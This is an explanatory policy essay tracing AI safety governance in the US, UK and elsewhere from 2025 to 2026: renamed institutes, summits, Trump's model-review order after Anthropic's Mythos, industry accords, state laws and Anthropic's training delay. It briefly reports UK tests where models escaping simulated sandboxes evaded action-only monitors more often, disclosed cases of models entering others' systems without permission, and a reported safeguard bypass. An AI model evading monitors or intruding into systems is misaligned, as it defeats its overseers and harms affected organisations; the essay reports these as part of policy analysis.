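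President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the first day of his second term, in January 2025, which ended companies' duty to report their largest training runs. Three days later he signed an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. That June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalled in May 2026. Companies had given the institute their models voluntarily, so it had never been able to limit them.

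Trump's officials continued those voluntary tests and extended the government's access to models. The centre's agreements to test models before release began under the Biden administration, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). In early May 2026 the centre signed new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, although its parent agency, NIST, later took down the announcement, according to CIO Dive.

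The centre had very little money for this work. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated the centre's funding for the 2026 fiscal year at about $15 million, part of it a loan from a government technology fund. The centre began with $10 million, and the think tank thought a minimal version would need $26 million a year. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, wants close to $100 million a year for it, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. On 25 June, a House committee advanced his bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

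Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported in July that the centre's director, Chris Fall, had resigned after three months and that the head of NIST would stand in. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) had already written to the White House to ask about a reported instruction to stop publishing test findings. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by November the "tiny" division had stopped publishing its research and still had no permanent leader. According to the same Associated Press story, carried by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026), the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

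By then the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In September Trump had signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

The centre's survival is weak evidence that Trump's officials shared the worries of 2023, because agencies often outlast the reasons for founding them, and this one was cheap. But because it survived, the administration already had people who knew how to examine new models when it later wanted to do so.

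### What Britain kept

In February 2025 the Labour government, which had replaced Sunak's, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Meyer (2025) reported in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute would no longer cover societal harms such as bias and misinformation, and would gain a team on criminal misuse that worked with the Home Office. Ian Hogarth, still its chair, insisted that its focus "from the start has been on security". That was only partly right, since Sunak's government had also asked it to study bias and manipulation.

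Critics of the 2023 statements had feared that talk of extinction would push bias off the agenda. The institute did drop bias, but fifteen months after the Bletchley summit, when extinction talk was also out of favour in government. Meyer explains the change as part of a strategy of aligning with Trump, which fits the timing much better. The warnings may still have contributed indirectly, because ministers had built the institute mainly around catastrophic risks, which probably made bias the easiest part to cut.

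Meyer also thought the institute no longer seemed to be working on the danger of AI escaping human control. Its later research suggests that it either kept that work or soon returned to it. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) describes tests in which researchers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed environments for running untrusted software). Recent models evaded a monitor that had access only to their actions more often than earlier ones did.

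The institute also kept its access to the labs. In *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, written the week Andy Burnham became prime minister, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) said the institute was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. By then it had served both Conservative and Labour governments, so neither Sunak's personal interest nor his party's explains why it lasted.

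### The summits after Bletchley

The summits changed more than the institutes did. France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and the title no longer included the word "safety". Vice President JD Vance told delegates that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, and that safety had been "the title of the conference a couple of years ago".

Every country at the Bletchley summit signed its declaration, which the British government of the time presented as the summit's main achievement. Fifteen months later, the United States and Britain both refused to sign the joint statement at the Paris summit. American officials objected to excessive regulation, although many observers thought the text's references to inclusive AI would have put Trump off anyway. British officials cited concerns about global governance and national security.

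Yoshua Bengio's international scientific report, which the Bletchley summit commissioned, lasted better, and its 2026 edition still covers loss of control. More than 100 experts worked on the report, and over thirty governments nominated its advisory panel. Scientists can continue a report after politicians lose interest, whereas a summit's subject depends on which leaders attend.

### How Mythos changed American policy

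Trump's officials had openly scorned the warnings. Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris, and David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, spoke of a "doomer industrial complex". But in early May 2026, the New York Times reported that the administration was discussing an executive order on oversight of new models, with a formal government review among the options.

Platformer attributed the change to Mythos, which Anthropic had announced in April. The model was so good at finding ways to break into software that officials considered it a danger to national security. Anthropic had given roughly 50 companies access to the model, and the White House opposed its plan to extend access to 120. The National Security Agency was meanwhile using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products.

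The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) also describes the release of Mythos as part of Trump's motivation for the executive order, and Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) describes the order as an attempt to strengthen the country's defences against such models.

Trump nearly abandoned the order, cancelling a signing planned for 21 May. He told reporters that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days to examine a model. Sacks, who had left his post in March, reportedly helped persuade Trump to hold the order back and dropped his opposition once the period was cut to 30 days.

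Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June. It differs from Biden's order in ways that reflect what prompted each.

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main prompt, by most accounts | ChatGPT and convincing fakes | Mythos and its skill at hacking |
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Those the NSA selects after classified tests of hacking ability |
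| What companies must do | Report on training, security and test results | Nothing; they may offer access for up to 30 days |
| Evading human control | Among the listed dangers | Not mentioned |

Biden's order used training compute as a proxy for danger, while Trump's order told the NSA to measure one danger, hacking. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls this a sounder basis for reviewing models. This is probably true for hacking, since a small model can be better at it than a large one. A test of known abilities is less useful for dangers that nobody has seen yet.

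### Voluntary review in practice

Under Section 3, the order cannot be read as authorising compulsory licences or approval before release. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos and its public version, Fable. The public lost access to both models. Another company had apparently told officials about a way to bypass the models' safeguards.

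On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. Axios reported on 8 July that officials had cleared a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that after Anthropic's experience no lab could treat such a request as optional. The Center is close to the Democrats, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a group on the right, similarly calls the scheme a de facto involuntary preapproval regime.

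Two cases in one month are a small sample. Anthropic was also in a bitter dispute with the Defense Department over military uses of its models, which may have affected how officials treated it, though Trump's allies denied this. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to the public in November, so the controls did not keep Fable off the market permanently. Even so, for part of that summer the government effectively decided when two leading labs could sell their best models, a power that Biden's order had not given it.

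In August, the administration completed its voluntary framework for testing AI models, but it had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had seen it.

On 29 September Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

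- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it acts as its makers intend) in training and in use
- an internal team that verifies those controls
- an independent outside auditor
- a committee of independent board members

The pause letter had called for outside audits in 2023. But the accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. The companies also promised to ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. By then, Anthropic had disclosed four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had reported incidents of their own.

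In October, Trump gave the AI portfolio to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton's task force had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*), so its report was due in early 2027. The government review discussed in May therefore existed by December 2026, but it had no published rules or law behind it.

### Warnings compared with demonstrated abilities

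This episode is a better test than 2023 of whether governments respond to warnings or to AI capabilities, because the government stayed the same. Both statements were public before Trump's officials took office, and the officials had mocked the view behind them. They reconsidered within about a month of seeing what Mythos could do. In 2023 a new model and a public warning arrived in the same fortnight, so the timing doesn't show which one governments responded to.

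The separation is still imperfect, because Anthropic itself announced Mythos's dangers, which was also a warning. However, officials did not have to rely on the company's word, since the NSA was using the model. Sacks's departure the month before had removed a powerful opponent of regulation. Platformer also cites a public backlash against data centres, which was setting the administration against its own voters. Mythos may have been the deciding factor for a government that was already wavering.

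Each demonstration also determined which danger the government took up. ChatGPT had led Biden to worry about faked voices and pictures, and Mythos led Trump to worry about hacking. Neither product demonstrated a risk of extinction, and neither president gave that risk a prominent place in his order. If this pattern holds, governments respond fastest to dangers they can try out for themselves. Warnings are then most likely to make a difference where no demonstration is possible, as with extinction. That was also the part of Sunak's agenda that products explained least well.

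A demonstrated AI ability can warn a country more effectively than a statement, but it can also make that country keener to race. Roussel and colleagues model two rival states that each decide whether to pause work on superintelligence or race for it, where racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Each state's decision depends partly on how bad it thinks a loss of control would be and partly on how much it would lose by coming second.

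A much simplified version of the trade-off shows how these pull against each other. Let a safe victory be worth 1, a catastrophe cost C, and a pause be worth P. A state that is sure of winning if it races does better to pause when

P > 0.85 − 0.15C

If P, the value of pausing, is 0.5, the state should pause once C exceeds about 2.3. If a new model convinces its leaders that a rival could gain far more from a pause, and P falls to 0.2, C must exceed about 4.3. Mythos could have raised both the fear of catastrophe and the fear of falling behind. Trump, with China in mind, shortened the review from 90 days to 30, as one would expect if both fears were at work.

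Roussel and colleagues count the 2023 statements as evidence of rising concern. But the perceptions that matter for a government's choice are its leaders', and Trump's officials had read the same warnings as a strategy to capture regulators.

### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Steve Wozniak signed it.

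This demand went further than the six-month pause called for in 2023 and had no fixed end. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, replied that a halt by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China", and cited the Chinese company Alibaba, which planned to invest more than $53 billion as it pursued superintelligence.

The American government's next major step was in the opposite direction. On 11 December Trump signed an order to discourage state AI laws and seek a federal law that would override them (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Many members of Congress, including Republicans, had opposed an earlier draft.

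The contrast with 2023 suggests that the audience mattered more than the text. When the 2023 extinction statement came out, the British prime minister was already talking to the labs about existential risk and wanted an international role. The 2025 statement had some of the same eminent signatories, but officials in Washington thought such warnings were a trick. The statement also came out six months before Mythos, so it had no comparable demonstration to support it. The response of one unreceptive government is not enough evidence that repeated warnings lose their effect everywhere.

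### A resignation and what followed

The next surge of public attention to AI risk began in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month (*AISN #81*) described the surge, but the centre is not a neutral judge, because it published the extinction statement and wants such attention. In the same period Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, but judged current models to be low-risk.

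David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left OpenAI by early October, calling its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports (2026). On 8 October Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The heads of the leading labs had joined the academics in warning the public in 2023, but some of the warnings were now about the labs themselves.

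Several official acts followed within weeks of Coxon's resignation, but it did not necessarily cause them. The White House accord came in the same month, but its clause on hacking matches incidents the companies disclosed, and the administration had been working on model review since spring. Clayton's task force followed in October, amid what DiMolfetta called growing global calls for AI safety measures. Those calls may have included the reaction to Coxon, though nobody has linked the task force to it.

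The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security came on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (The Next Web, 2026), it includes promises of outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but no deadlines or common limits on risk. These promises are more specific than those in the Bletchley Declaration, but the United States and China, which both signed that declaration, did not sign the Paris Call. Neither did Google or Meta, although both had signed Trump's accord six weeks earlier.

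On 23 November António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for a global framework on AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. His appeal put AI risk before every member state but did not bind them, so like the extinction statement, it depends on governments to make policy.

### State laws with binding duties

American states adopted the firmest rules, and they did so before Coxon resigned, so the resignation cannot have caused them. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026. The superintelligence statement cannot have caused SB 53 either, because it came out a month after the law was signed.

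The three laws require large frontier developers to do some of what the pause letter had asked for. From January 2027, New York's law requires companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, 2026). California allows 15 days for incident reports and protects whistleblowers. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Morrison Foerster's July 2026 note *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls this the first such requirement in any state.

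Illinois came closer to the pause letter's proposal for outside auditing than the federal government did in 2023. As with Biden's order, the resemblance does not show that legislators took the idea from the letter. The first compulsory audit also comes five years after the letter, a long delay for a supposed effect, with many products and incidents in between.

Legislators kept passing state AI laws despite Trump's order against them. Local politicians of both parties had no plans to stop, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Concern about AI had evidently spread beyond the two leaders and small groups of advisers who were so important in 2023.

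### Anthropic delays a model

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. In 2023 no lab publicly postponed a training run in response to the pause letter, so the delay comes closer to what the letter asked for than anything the labs did then.

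Anthropic's measures still fall far short of the joint, verifiable pause that the letter called for. The company acted alone and continued its smaller-scale research. It also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop further AI capabilities.

Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Coxon's resignation two months earlier had embarrassed the company and might have influenced the decision, but the only evidence for this is the timing. The company could equally have acted because of its own tests or because it feared further government restrictions like those of June.

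The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, modelled the six-week training delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026). Its median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay's length. A low figure is plausible because rival labs can keep training and Anthropic's researchers can use the time to prepare a better run. The estimate does not show what a pause by every lab would have achieved, because rivals would also have stopped training.

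The delay may have even less effect on investment. A company that postpones a training run still has its data centres and chips, and can use them to serve customers or run smaller experiments. The delay would reduce spending across the industry only if Anthropic cancelled or postponed orders for computing power and other companies left that capacity unused.
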